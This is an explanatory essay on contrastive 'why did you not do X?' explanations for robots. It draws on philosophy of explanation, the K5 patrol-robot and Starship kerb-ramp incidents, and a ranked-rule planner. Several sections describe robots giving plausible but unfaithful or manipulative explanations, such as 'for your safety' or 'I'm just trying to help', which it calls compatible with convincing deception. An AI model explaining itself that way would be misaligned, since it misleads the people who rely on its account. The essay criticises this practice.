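# Contrastive explanation of robot behaviour: answering "why did you not do X?" from the robot's own decision process

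## What a "why did you not" question asks for

A contrastive explanation tells someone why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such explanations for decades, mostly those that people give each other. In computer science, Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) traces the demand for them back to MYCIN, an early medical expert system whose users could ask "Why didn't you do X?" The question is more immediate with robots, because the person asking often shares a kitchen, corridor or pavement with the robot and has just watched it do something odd.

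*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it set off for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user asks why, believing there is a cold can in the refrigerator, and the reply "your younger brother drank it this morning" corrects that belief. A full account of everything the robot computed would bury that reply, and Sakai and Nagai warn that it would be far more than a user could take in. The robot therefore needs some estimate of what the user expected it to do.

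### Fact, foil and the unspoken "rather than"

A contrastive question has the form "why A and not B?", where A is the *fact*, what the robot did, and B is the *foil*, the alternative the asker had in mind. Here the fact is going to the pantry and the foil is going to the refrigerator. People rarely say both halves aloud. If someone asks "Why are you going to the pantry?", the listener has to guess the foil. Asking "Why did you not go to the refrigerator?" makes the foil explicit, and the asker can leave out the fact because both parties can see it.

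Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, holds that every why-question contains a "rather than", whether stated or implied. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already shown in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the right answer depends on which alternatives the asker has in mind. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "Adam", the asker wants to know why it was he who ate it and not someone else. With the stress on "apple", the asker wants to know why he chose that fruit, and with the stress on "eat", perhaps why he didn't give it back to Eve uneaten. "Because he was hungry" answers the question about eating but not the one about fruit. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class, and observes that speakers rarely state it because context usually makes it clear.

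Sometimes the context doesn't supply a specific foil. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, points out that "Why P?" can then be read as "Why P rather than not P?", so even this question has a foil. He also notes that "rather than" assumes the fact and the foil exclude each other. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, but Adam meant to eat both and began with the nearer one, a correct answer has to start by correcting that assumption. The same is true when someone asks a robot why it fetched only the first parcel and it was about to fetch the second anyway.

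An explanation that assumes the wrong foil is useless even when it is true. The stock example in this literature is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The journalist wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. A robot can make the same mistake when a person who expected it to steer round a box asks "why did you stop?" and it explains why it did not drive through the box.

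### A cause that makes the difference

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that the foil determines which of an event's many causes explain it. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. A failure to stock food may explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. Both caused the famine, but each answers only one of these questions.

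Lipton's rule for a good answer is known as the difference condition. To explain why the fact happened rather than the foil, one must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart on the foil's side. His example comes from another philosopher, David Lewis, who went to Monash University in Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash had invited him, which explains the choice if Oxford had not. If both had invited him, the Monash invitation was still a cause of his going there, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain the choice either, since he had good friends in both places. Lewis's own rule was to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. Lipton objects that this rule accepts the Monash invitation as an explanation even if Oxford also invited him.

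The procedure resembles a controlled experiment, which compares two cases to find what one has and the other lacks. It also shortens the explanation by leaving out causes the two cases share. Lipton imagines giving the owner of a car that belches black smoke a complete list of the conditions that produced it. Many of those conditions also keep the engine running, so removing one might stop the car from working. Asking why the car smokes rather than running normally leads to the fault. Much the same holds for robots, because most of the processes that run when a robot declines to do something also run when it complies.

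Lipton acknowledges that he has no general rule for which absences count as a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, which is plainly irrelevant to the question of Monash versus Oxford, but Lipton's condition as stated does not explain why. He also acknowledges that real cases tend to contain several differences, some of which favour opposite outcomes. Gijsbers objects that Lipton treats two kinds of question as one. The first kind concerns a single case with several possible outcomes, such as why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away. The second compares two cases, such as why Smith caught a disease and Jones did not, and a proper answer has to apply the same generalisation to each man.

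Miller keeps these two questions apart and gives the difference condition a form that a computer can work with. His starting point is the causal model, a graph of variables with rules that fix the value of each from the values of others. An intervention on such a model forces one variable to a new value and recomputes everything that depends on it. For a fact and a foil, Miller defines the answer as a pair of value assignments to the same variables:

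- the first, X = x, is at least part of a cause of the fact in the situation as it was;
- the second, X = y, would be at least part of a cause of the foil in some other situation that the model allows;
- x and y differ on every variable in the pair, which is the difference condition;
- the pair leaves out no variable that could be added without breaking the other requirements.

Miller's informal example is a program that labels pictures of animals and has labelled one "crow". If a user asks why it chose that label, the program might list beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If the user asks why it chose crow rather than magpie, it should leave out most of that list, because the user already knows the animal is a bird, and a magpie has a beak and feathers too. It should give only the differences, such as the magpie's white colouring. In his formal example, which uses a table of insects,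 a bee and a fly both have six legs and five eyes. The answer to "why bee rather than fly?" is therefore that the insect has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings.

If the model allows no situation in which the foil happens, no such pair exists, and Miller thinks the right reply is that the foil was impossible. A wheeled robot asked why it didn't take the stairs can give that answer without explaining further. In a question like "why did you take the lift today, when you took the ramp yesterday?", both events happened. Miller defines such questions separately, with each half of the pair coming from an actual situation.

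His model also describes what causes the program's output, which may differ from what causes things in the world. The program prints "spider" because the animal has eight legs, even though the animal's genes are what make it a spider, and the printed label is what needs explaining.

### Working out a foil that nobody has stated

All of this assumes that the answerer knows the foil. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer it. They wrote three versions of each of five short scenarios, 15 vignettes in total, and recruited 200 participants in the United States. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The asker might mean why Sally did it instead of Frank, why she opened the window instead of leaving it shut, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. About a quarter of the participants chose among such readings.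 The rest were split into three groups that never saw the why-question. One group read the scene and judged what could happen next (prior expectation), another learned the outcome and judged which alternative came closest to it (closeness), and the third learned the outcome and judged what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

Across the 45 options in the 15 vignettes, the share of people who picked a foil correlated most strongly with hindsight expectation, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. One version of the window scene suggests that this is because the outcome changes which alternatives seem worth asking about. In that version, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than the window, and it is hotter outside than in. Before anything happens, a reader might well expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened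 the window, the reader supposes that she too was hot, or wanted to do Frank a favour, and wonders why she did not use the air conditioning.

The ranking deserves some caution because prior and hindsight expectation correlated at 0.86, which makes their effects hard to separate. However, a second analysis, of individual choices, also favoured hindsight and found prior expectation worse than a uniform guess. The hindsight question ("what could have happened instead?") is also close to a request for the foil itself, which may explain some of its success. Participants chose from three ready-made foils and read the question in print, without tone of voice. Someone questioning a robot in person supplies stress and gesture, which should make the foil easier to identify if the robot can use them.

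Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same vignettes to four language models, drawing 50 answers per question. The most frequent foil matched people's in 12 of 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B and in 10 for GPT-5.2, but only in 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' choices were also only weakly related to their own judgments. Hindsight expectation accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choice in people, but 37% in GPT-5.2, 31% in Llama, 16% in Mistral and 3% in Qwen. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three judgments predicted any model's foils better than a uniform guess. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, and two of them are small, so newer systems may well do better. Besch and Gerstenberg advise that chatbot users may have to state the foil. A robot could also ask, "Do you mean instead of the refrigerator?"

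### Faithful, plausible and scripted answers

Even if the robot has the right foil, it can give the wrong answer, and the listener may never find out.

A delivery robot stops at the foot of a ramp. Its battery is at 18%, and its software rules out ramps whenever the charge is below 20%. Nothing else affected the decision. The customer waiting at the top asks, "Why did you not take the ramp?" The robot could reply "for your safety" or "my battery is below 20%".

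The battery reply is a *faithful explanation*, one that names the factor that produced the decision in the robot's own process. "For your safety" is a *plausible explanation*, one that a listener finds convincing whether or not it is faithful. It is probably also a *scripted answer*, wording fixed in advance that does not depend on how the robot reached its decision. These labels can overlap. The battery reply is faithful, and most people would also find it plausible. A scripted answer can be correct by luck. If the manufacturer had the robot play "my battery is low" at every refused ramp, the recording would be true when the battery was the reason but false when an obstacle was.

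If the battery is now charged to 25% and nothing else changes, the robot will climb the ramp. The customer who heard "my battery is below 20%" will expect this. The customer who heard "for your safety" has no reason to, since the ramp is as steep as before and the same people are standing on it. That customer will keep walking down to the robot and carrying parcels up by hand, or will see the robot climb and wonder what happened to the danger. If instead the battery stays at 18% and everybody leaves the ramp, the safety answer suggests that the robot will climb, but it will stay where it is. Each answer implies *counterfactuals*, statements of what the robot would have done had some condition been different, and only the battery answer implies true ones. People use explanations to predict what a machine will do next and to decide what to change, and they need true counterfactuals for both.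 This is the basic reason why an answer has to correspond to the process behind the decision.

"For your safety" does not explain the refusal, even if it is true. The company may have chosen the 20% threshold because a robot that loses power halfway up could roll back into someone. That would be a good reason for having the rule, and a fuller reply could include it. But the company also cared about safety yesterday, when the robot had a full battery and took the same ramp with people on it. Like the invitation that both universities sent, the concern for safety was present in both cases, so it fails Lipton's test.

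Faithfulness also differs from truth about the robot's situation. If the ramp is wet and slippery but the robot cannot detect water, "the ramp is slippery" would be a true and sensible answer, but not a faithful one. If the battery gauge is broken and reads 18% when the real charge is 60%, the faithful answer is that the gauge reads 18%. This answer can lead a technician to the faulty gauge, and an outsider can check it against the recorded reading and hold the manufacturer to it.

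Listeners can seldom tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one on the spot, so there is a strong temptation to settle for plausibility. Sakai and Nagai remark that people commonly believe a robot will not lie and that what it knows is correct. If so, people may be less likely to question a plausible falsehood from a robot than the same falsehood from a shop assistant. A faithful answer can still disappoint someone who wants a purpose or a justification as well as a cause.

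Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, put "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the highest of three rungs of causal reasoning, above noticing regularities and predicting the effects of an action, because it requires working out what would have happened under different conditions. How hard that is depends on the robot's *decision architecture*, the parts of its software that select actions and the way they connect. A robot with ranked rules rejects the alternative because it would have broken a higher-ranked rule than any the chosen action broke. A route planner adds up penalties for each possible path and compares the totals, so the answer is whatever made the rejected path's total higher. A behaviour tree is a branching arrangement of checks and actions that the robot runs repeatedly, so the answer is the check whose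 result led to one action instead of the other. A neural driving planner computes its path from learned numbers that have no everyday names, so a readable reason exists only if the designers have made the computation pass through concepts people know. When engineers script the answers or a language model writes them, the explanation can come from a part of the system that wasn't involved in choosing the action.

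## A patrol robot that did not call the police

In 2019 the police department of Huntington Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, was testing a patrol robot in the city's largest park. When a fight broke out in the car park, a bystander named Cogo Guebara pressed the emergency alert button on the robot, which had "POLICE" written across it. She expected officers to come, but the robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its programmed route, stopping now and then to tell people to keep the park clean.

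Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, use this incident to argue that a robot among people owes them an accurate account of how it came to act. Their brief description places the incident on a boardwalk in Santa Clarita, but news reports from the time place it in Salt Lake Park, Huntington Park. Those reports also include where the button's signal went, which any answer to Guebara would have needed to include.

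### Where the call went

The robot was a K5, a 400-pound machine that the police leased from its manufacturer, Knightscope. In June the department had described it to the Associated Press (2019) as an extra set of eyes for places that officers might not have time to patrol. The department had made a stronger claim to the city council, in a staff report released through a records request. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* quotes the report as saying that the robot could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal".

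The alert button called Knightscope, not the police, according to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed* and Felton's *Californian RoboCop Had To Deal With Its First Crime* (2019), which drew on the same NBC News story. The police could not watch the robot's live video either. Guebara told NBC that the robot "just kept ringing and ringing" as she pushed the button, and neither article reports whether anyone at Knightscope answered. Another witness phoned the police. The police chief said that the robot was on trial and that the department would eventually connect it to the police dispatch centre.

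The button seems to have been connected to police dispatchers within months. In February 2020, Knightscope wrote in *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) that the button reached them immediately. The same post reproduces a police analysis that describes the robot as "operating at full capacity" from June to December 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the chief's remarks that autumn. The October reports are better evidence about the button because they are specific and the chief had no reason to invent a shortcoming in his own department's robot.

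### Possible answers to "why won't you call the police?"

Suppose Guebara had put the question aloud and the robot could reply. The fact is that her button press rang Knightscope, and the foil is that it rang the police. Here are some answers it might have given:

- "This button calls Knightscope. It isn't connected to the police yet, so dial 911." This fits the reports. It gives the difference between what happened and what she expected, and it implies a true counterfactual, since with the connection in place her press would have reached a dispatcher.
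- "I am here to keep the park safe." That may be why the city wanted a robot, but the city would have wanted the same thing if the button had worked as she expected. The reply fails Lipton's test in the same way as "for your safety" did at the foot of the ramp.
- "I have not detected an emergency." Anyone who had heard that the robot could spot a potential criminal might believe this. Nothing in the reports suggests that its sensors had any say in where the call went. The reply could also do harm, because Guebara might have spent time trying to convince the robot that the fight was serious.
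- "I can't leave the pavement." Gizmodo reports that the robot could travel only on cement walkways, so this is probably true. It explains why the robot did not drive over to the fight, which is a different question.
- "I patrol this park and remind visitors not to drop litter." Arnold and colleagues suggest that the robot might state its role and tasks, perhaps before anyone asks. That could have sent Guebara to her phone sooner. It leaves the button unexplained, though, and a button marked for emergencies suggests that emergencies are part of the role.
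- "Only an authorised city official can change my route." This is also a suggestion from Arnold and colleagues, as the counterfactual part of a contrastive answer. The news reports do not say who could redirect the robot. Even if the claim is true, a new route would not have called the police.

Only the first reply answers her question, but its word "won't" is misleading because it suggests a refusal. The reports give no sign that the robot's software ever weighed calling the police against something else. The option did not exist, so Miller's reply that the foil was impossible applies here. If Knightscope had recorded the first reply and left it in the robot, the reply would have become false when the department connected the button.

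### Causes, and the flagpole's shadow

Arnold and colleagues object to a habit in research on explainable AI. When nobody can read how a system works, as with a deep neural network, researchers often produce an approximation that people can follow and call it an explanation, even though it may be wrong about what made the system act. They don't mind this much for a chess program such as AlphaZero, whose moves are just as good without an explanation. But people near a robot on a pavement act on what they believe about it, so Arnold and colleagues ask that its explanations be accurate about causes, purposes and norms.

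The causal part has to cover both the processes inside the robot and the picture of its surroundings that it acted on. This matters most when something goes wrong. A robot that drops an object may have a faulty gripper, or it may have wrongly registered an instruction to let go, and an onlooker cannot tell which. If the robot can truthfully say that it would have held on if its gripper had not failed, the onlooker knows what needs repair. The robot can give that answer only if its software represents what it was trying to do.

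To show why predicting a robot's behaviour from outside is not enough to explain it, they borrow an example from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun and the length of a flagpole's shadow can work out the height of the pole. But the shadow does not explain the height, because the pole helps to produce the shadow and not the other way round. In the same way, someone may find a pattern linking a robot's inputs to its behaviour, and predict well from it, without knowing what generates the behaviour. The robot's architecture corresponds to the pole and its behaviour to the shadow. A regular visitor to Salt Lake Park who had noticed that the robot kept rolling whenever somebody pressed the button could have predicted what happened to Guebara without knowing who was receiving the calls.

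The analogy fits bad explanations that somebody reconstructs from the robot's behaviour afterwards, because they infer a cause from its effect. It fits a pattern linking inputs to outputs less well, since inputs often do cause outputs. In the ramp example, the battery reading is an input, and it is the right answer. But a correlation cannot establish whether the software used the reading when it ruled out the ramp.

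### Purposes and norms

People also need to know what a robot will do next. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat a stated purpose as an implicit commitment and require it to match a goal that the robot's software is actually pursuing. If it does, the listener can apply the explanation to new situations. In their example, someone who knows that a robot is searching for a ball can tell that it would have looked in the opposite corner had the ball been there.

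Norms matter because a robot pursues its goals in places that already have rules. A robot low on power, for example, may stand still because a child is blocking its charging station. Unless the explanation mentions the child, the listener sees only a failure to recharge, not which alternative the robot ruled out or why.

However, a robot can easily be made to talk about norms that have no effect on its behaviour. Arnold and colleagues imagine a robot that says "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help". They call such language "crass and manipulative" if no norm guides the system, because nothing then connects the norm in the sentence to how the robot selects its actions. We trust people who say they are trying to help partly because we expect the wish to help to change what they do. The robot's sentence invites the same trust, but the robot would act the same way if the sentence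 were deleted.

Knightscope's publicity comes close to the imagined case. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* quotes the company as insisting, in a post about damage to another K5, in Hayward, California, that "these robots are just trying to help humans!" This is less troubling from a company in a press release than from a robot speaking to somebody whose call for help has just gone to the wrong place. Still, the claim has the same defect unless something in the K5 represents helping and affects what it does. Arnold and colleagues accept a bare "I'm sorry" as idiom. They would also accept a robot that refuses to give an answer by saying "helping is not allowed while taking the test", provided that its architecture can account for the rule.

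### What makes the answer accountable

All of this depends on correspondence, which means that each element of an explanation has to match something in the process that selected the action. Arnold and colleagues argue that when a robot cites a rule or a goal, it makes a claim about how its system works, and that claim is right or wrong whatever its effect on the listener. They warn that without correspondence, explainability is compatible with "convincing deception". To check an explanation, an outsider also needs records, such as a log of what the robot sensed and did.

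An accountable explanation of a robot's behaviour sometimes has to cover the service around the robot as well as its decision process, including who answers its calls. The patrol robot's software may have contained nothing about who would answer. In that case, a strictly faithful reply would have been that Guebara pressed the button and the robot called its stored number, which would not have helped her. Somebody at Knightscope or the police department knew that the number was not a police number. The robot could have told her this only if one of them had supplied that fact and kept it current.

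Arnold and colleagues also separate explaining from excusing. An explanation that mentions a norm describes why the robot acted. It does not clear the robot of blame or shift responsibility to it from its designers. They fear that a demand for justifications would encourage justifying language whether or not the designers had given norms any real weight. They also reject an argument by the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, which they take to be that such explanations relieve designers of responsibility. In their view, a genuine reference to a norm lets others trace that norm to what the designers put in the robot. The wording of their abstract, which asks for accuracy along "justificatory" lines, is looser than this distinction requires. It is most sensibly read as meaning that an accurate explanation supplies facts that a justification would need, and other people judge whether those facts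 are good enough.

### A delivery robot in the kerb ramp

The second incident took place in Pittsburgh on 21 October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue towards a kerb cut, the short ramp that lets wheels pass from road to pavement. A knee-high food delivery robot made by Starship Technologies was sitting on the ramp. In her account, which the National Center on Disability and Journalism excerpts, the robot did not move as the walk signal was ending. She posted that it had "trapped" her on the road, and the University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots less than two hours later.

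Arnold and colleagues write that Starship had designed the robot to wait at that spot until the light let it cross. They blame the robot's lack of any concept of blocking others or of being asked to move. Without such a concept, people can deal with the violation only afterwards, when the harm may already have happened. *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), in the student newspaper The Pitt News, reports that a company spokesman instead blamed a mapping error at this one intersection and said the robots should wait behind the ramp. He apologised and said that the company had corrected the map.

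These accounts conflict about the design, but they also answer different questions. A mapping error can explain why the robot waited in the ramp rather than behind it, but not why it did not move aside when a wheelchair came towards it. If Arnold and colleagues are right that the robot had no rule for giving way, that would explain it, and a better map would not fix the problem. Some evidence from the same day supports their view. Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, told The Pitt News that she had met one of the robots in the middle of a pavement and could not get round it, which a mapped waiting place at a crossing would not explain.

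After looking at the robot's own camera footage, Starship issued a second statement that took back its apology. Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed* that the spokesman now said he was glad Ackerman had been able to travel "past the robot without stopping". Ackerman stood by the word "trapped", which according to Pittsburgh City Paper referred to the change she had to make to her path. The company also said it had altered the map to leave more room at the ramp. The footage may bear on how serious the obstruction was, but not on why the robot was in the ramp, and the second statement gave no new explanation for where it had stopped.

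Serve, another maker of delivery robots, gave less of an explanation after a later incident. Futurism's *Protect and Swerve* reports that the company said its robots are designed to navigate safely around mobility devices and people with disabilities. That aim applies to every trip, so it cannot explain why this one went differently.

Ackerman was not a customer waiting for food, so an explanation in a customer's app would never have reached her. She later co-authored *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021), a study based on 24 interviews with officials, companies, activists and disabled residents. It considers what accountability is owed to people who encounter such devices involuntarily. These people may have nothing to ask except the robot in front of them.

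### An answer in time

Guebara needed the police while the fight was still going on. Arnold and colleagues point out that a person in the street cannot wait for a thorough audit of a robot's architecture, but that this does not justify giving them a slogan instead. The answer has to be short and still match how the system works.

A short answer depends on a good guess about what the listener has misunderstood. Someone who keeps pressing an alert button evidently believes that it summons help, so the reply should first say that the button does not reach the police. Details about the trial and the dispatch centre can wait until she asks. Arnold and colleagues built a simulated shopping robot that works roughly this way, giving a brief answer first and more on request.

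Explaining also takes computing time and the listener's attention. People pass each other in corridors without announcing each turn, and a robot can usually do the same. But a hospital delivery robot might say "This is for the fourth floor" before anybody asks, so that staff can tell it if the third floor needs the delivery first. Time can also be part of the reason for an action. A robot may say it moved faster than usual to avoid keeping someone waiting only if its planner took the wait into account when choosing the speed.

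Even a prompt and accurate answer is sometimes not much use. Ackerman needed the Starship robot to move, and she would still have been in the road if it had told her about its map instead.

### Prediction, exclusion, signs and attendants

Arnold and colleagues concede that for some joint tasks, being able to predict a robot may matter more than being able to explain it. They add that explanation is then a lower priority, and that nobody should relabel successful prediction as another kind of explanation. The concession applies to much of ordinary life with robots, and even to part of Guebara's problem, since the prediction "this button will not bring the police" would have been enough to make her use a phone. The reason becomes useful once conditions change. Someone who knew only that the button never brought the police would have gone on avoiding it after the department connected it, unless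 they also knew about the missing connection and so knew what to ask about.

The philosopher Scott Robbins makes a more radical argument, summarised by Arnold and colleagues, that black-box systems should not be used at all in fields where their outcomes are unacceptable without a direct, factual explanation. The point of such a system is to find patterns without anyone fixing the relevant considerations in advance. When some considerations are too important to leave open, such as preventing racial bias in loan decisions, choosing a black-box system is already a mistake, and no later explanation will repair it.

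This is a strong argument against attaching a soothing explanation to an opaque planner. Arnold and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that accountability may mean ruling out some systems because of their design. But so far as anyone has reported, Robbins's rule would not have prevented either of the incidents they discuss. An engineer can explain in a sentence that a call went to the wrong recipient, or that a waiting place was in the wrong part of a map. The people affected lacked the explanation because nobody had arranged for them to get it. The rule also requires someone to decide in advance where explanations are indispensable, which can depend on who is passing. Most pedestrians don't need to know why a small robot is sitting in a kerb ramp, but someone who needs the ramp may.

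The robot does not always have to do the explaining. If a label beside the K5's button had read "Calls Knightscope. For police dial 911", Guebara would have known before pressing it that it did not call the police. Anyone could have photographed the label and compared it with what the button did. The word "POLICE" on the robot was in effect already a label, and it misled her. A label works well here because the reason the police were not called was the same for every press. Like any scripted answer, it would fail where the reason varies.

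A human attendant can do more. Arnold and colleagues accept that some robots may be unsuitable for very social settings unless a person accompanies them and can explain with more authority what they can do. Ackerman recalled that over the summer, before the robots on her campus began to travel alone, they usually had a handler a few feet behind them. Starship brought back human supervision when testing resumed that Friday. An attendant could have pulled the robot out of the ramp, and one in Salt Lake Park could have phoned the police. But an attendant without access to the robot's map or its decision would, like any bystander, have to guess from its behaviour why it had stopped where it did.

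## A shopping robot that ranks its rules

Some robots choose what to do by checking possible plans against an explicit list of rules. Such a robot can answer "why did you not do X?" by checking X against the same rules, so nobody has to guess the reason from its behaviour. Arnold and colleagues hold that an explanation must match the process behind the action. They describe a system that checks plans this way and demonstrate it on a simulated errand called ShopWorld.

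A robot goes to a shop that sells two things, a pair of glasses and a watch. Its owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one of them. It can pick things up, put them down, buy them and leave, and nothing in the shop stops it from leaving without paying.

### Two rules and their order

The robot has two rules. The first is the errand, to leave the shop holding as many of the items as possible. The second is a ban on shoplifting, which says never to leave while holding an unbought item. The researchers write both in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

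- X means "at the next step";
- G means "now and at every later step", or "always";
- F means "now or at some later step", or "eventually";
- U means "until", so that "A U B" says A stays true until B becomes true, and B does become true.

For an item x, the errand is F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore), which means that at some point the robot has left the shop holding x. The ban on stealing is G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore), which means that the robot is never outside the shop holding an x it has not bought. Violation enumeration language, the researchers' version of the logic, also has the quantifiers "some" and "every". It can count the items for which a rule fails, so stealing two items is worse than stealing one, and bringing home one item is better than bringing home none.

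Each rule has a priority and a weight. Rules of equal priority trade off against each other, with the weights as the exchange rate, so that k violations of a rule with weight w cost k × w. Rules of different priority do not trade off at all. The planner will accept any number of violations of a lower rule to avoid a single violation of a higher one. Arnold and colleagues compare the rule against killing people with the rule against forgetting the name of someone you have met: no number of forgotten names would justify killing a party guest. In ShopWorld the ban has the higher priority, which puts the main ways the trip can end in this order, from best to worst:

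| How the trip ends | Items stolen (higher rule) | Items left behind (lower rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses, leaves the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch, leaves the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys one item, steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steals one item, leaves the other | 1 | 1 |
| Steals both | 2 | 0 |

The order depends on the rules' priorities. If the two rules had equal priority and equal weight, buying one item and stealing the other would count as one violation, the same as buying one and leaving the other, so the robot would have no reason to obey the ban on theft on this trip.

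### From rules to a plan

The planner in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) first turns each rule into a finite state machine, a small program that moves between a few states according to what is true at each step. The machine for the ban and the glasses needs only two states, "not stolen" and "stolen". It moves to "stolen" if the robot is ever outside holding unbought glasses, and stays there. The errand has a similar machine that moves from "not obtained" to "obtained". With two rules and two items, there are four machines.

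The method accepts only rules that a finite stretch of behaviour can either break, as with a ban, or fulfil, as with an errand. It would not accept a rule such as "keep picking up the watch again and again for ever".

The planner then combines the machines with its model of the shop. Each combined state records where everything is and which state each machine is in, so it includes all the history needed to apply the rules. For a rule like "show the receipt before leaving", the machine's state records whether the robot has already shown the receipt, which the positions of the robot and the goods might not reveal. A plan is a path through these combined states. It earns a point whenever an errand machine reaches "obtained" and loses one whenever a ban machine reaches "stolen". The planner keeps a separate total for each of the two priorities and compares plans on the higher-priority total first.

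The robot finds the best path using value iteration, a standard algorithm that gives every combined state a value and then revises the values repeatedly. Each revision sets a state's value to the best that any available action can achieve, counting the immediate points and the value of the state the action leads to. When the values stop changing, the robot can follow the best action from each state.

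Suppose the robot is in the shop, holding the glasses it has paid for. If it leaves now, it gains one errand point. If it picks up the watch and leaves with both, it gains two errand points but loses a point on the ban. The planner compares scores on the ban first, so leaving now is better. The same reasoning, carried back to the start, produces the plan of picking up one item, buying it and leaving. In the published example, the robot buys the glasses.

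### Three kinds of reply

The system answers questions of the form "why ψ?", where ψ is a statement about the robot's behaviour that the logic can express. "Why did you not buy the watch?" asks about the statement "I never bought the watch", and the foil is the opposite, buying it at some point. Kasenberg and colleagues give a procedure with three branches:

1. The program checks whether the statement is true of what the robot did. If it isn't, the question rests on a false premise and the robot corrects it. "Why didn't you buy anything?" gets the reply "I bought the glasses."
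2. If the statement is true, the program runs the planner with the foil as its only rule. If no plan can achieve the foil, the robot says that it was impossible. This is the reply to "Why didn't you buy everything?"
3. If the foil was possible, the program adds it to the robot's rules at a priority above all the others and plans again. The result is the plan that includes the foil and otherwise breaks the rules as little as possible. The robot compares this plan with what it did.

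Researchers also answer "why did you not do X?" for ordinary planners by making the planner produce a new plan that includes X. Ranked rules add a readable standard for comparing that plan with the original.

Taking the best version of the foil keeps the comparison fair. There are several ways to leave the shop with everything, and stealing both items is one of the worst. If the robot compared its trip with stealing both, it could make almost any decision look good. If the best version of the foil is worse than what the robot did, every other version is worse too, so one comparison is enough.

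The question "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" reaches the third branch because the robot could have done this by stealing. In the new plan, the robot picks up both items, buys only the watch and leaves, so it steals one item and leaves none behind. On the real trip, it stole nothing and left one item behind. The robot first replies that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules". The user can then ask how it would have done that, which rules it would have broken and how that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with the unbought glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

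This answer is faithful because it gives the ranking that put one trip above the other. It is still a reconstruction, since the planner may not have evaluated that particular theft before the robot left the shop. Arnold and colleagues say only that the comparison "well approximates" the robot's reasoning. The approximation holds because the same planner applies the same rules both times.

The robot bought the glasses, but in the alternative trip it buys the watch and steals the glasses. Buying the glasses and stealing the watch would have scored the same and been closer to what happened. The procedure selects an alternative using only the rules, so it does not favour the closer one.

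The program also stores the smallest set of facts that proves each violation. For the imagined theft, these facts are that at step 3 the robot had left the shop, was holding the glasses and had not bought them. The spoken replies don't use this evidence, but an outsider would need it, along with a log of the real trip, to check a count of violations.

Writing the questions in logic makes mistakes in them easier to find. In the 2020 paper's table of sample questions, the formula for "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" has "for every item" where it needs "for some item". The printed formula therefore means "Why did you leave the store with nothing?" That question has a false premise, because the robot left with the glasses. Arnold and colleagues print the correct formula a year later.

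The robot's wording can also misstate a comparison that the program has made correctly. The robot says "but that would have broken more important rules" whenever the alternative is worse. If the owner asks "Why did you buy anything?", the best trip without a purchase is to leave with nothing, which breaks the errand rule twice instead of once. By the published method, the robot would still give the same reply, although the alternative breaks only the less important rule. The follow-up questions would reveal the real difference, but an owner who stopped after the first reply would have the wrong reason.

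### Why the glasses and not the watch?

The robot stole nothing and left one item behind. If it had bought the watch instead of the glasses, it would also have stolen nothing and left one item behind. So the true answer to "why the glasses and not the watch?" is that the robot's rules favoured neither.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) contains a very similar conversation. When the user asks "Why did you buy the glasses?", the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them and that this "would not have broken more important rules". When the user asks how, the robot describes buying the watch instead.

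The user in that conversation never mentions the watch. The program takes the unspoken foil to be "not buying the glasses", and the planner finds the best trip that fits. But the user might have wanted to know why the robot bought the glasses instead of bringing the money home. The answer would still be about the watch, because the planner ranks leaving with nothing below the watch.

The rules consider price only in limiting what the robot can buy, so "the glasses were cheaper" could mislead an owner even if it were true. An owner who believed it would expect the robot to switch to the watch if the shop cut the watch's price, but the robot might well go on buying glasses. "I could afford only one" is a better answer because the shortage of money did affect the plan, but it explains why the robot bought one item rather than two. The shortage applied equally to both items, so this answer fails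 Lipton's test as an explanation of why the robot chose the glasses over the watch.

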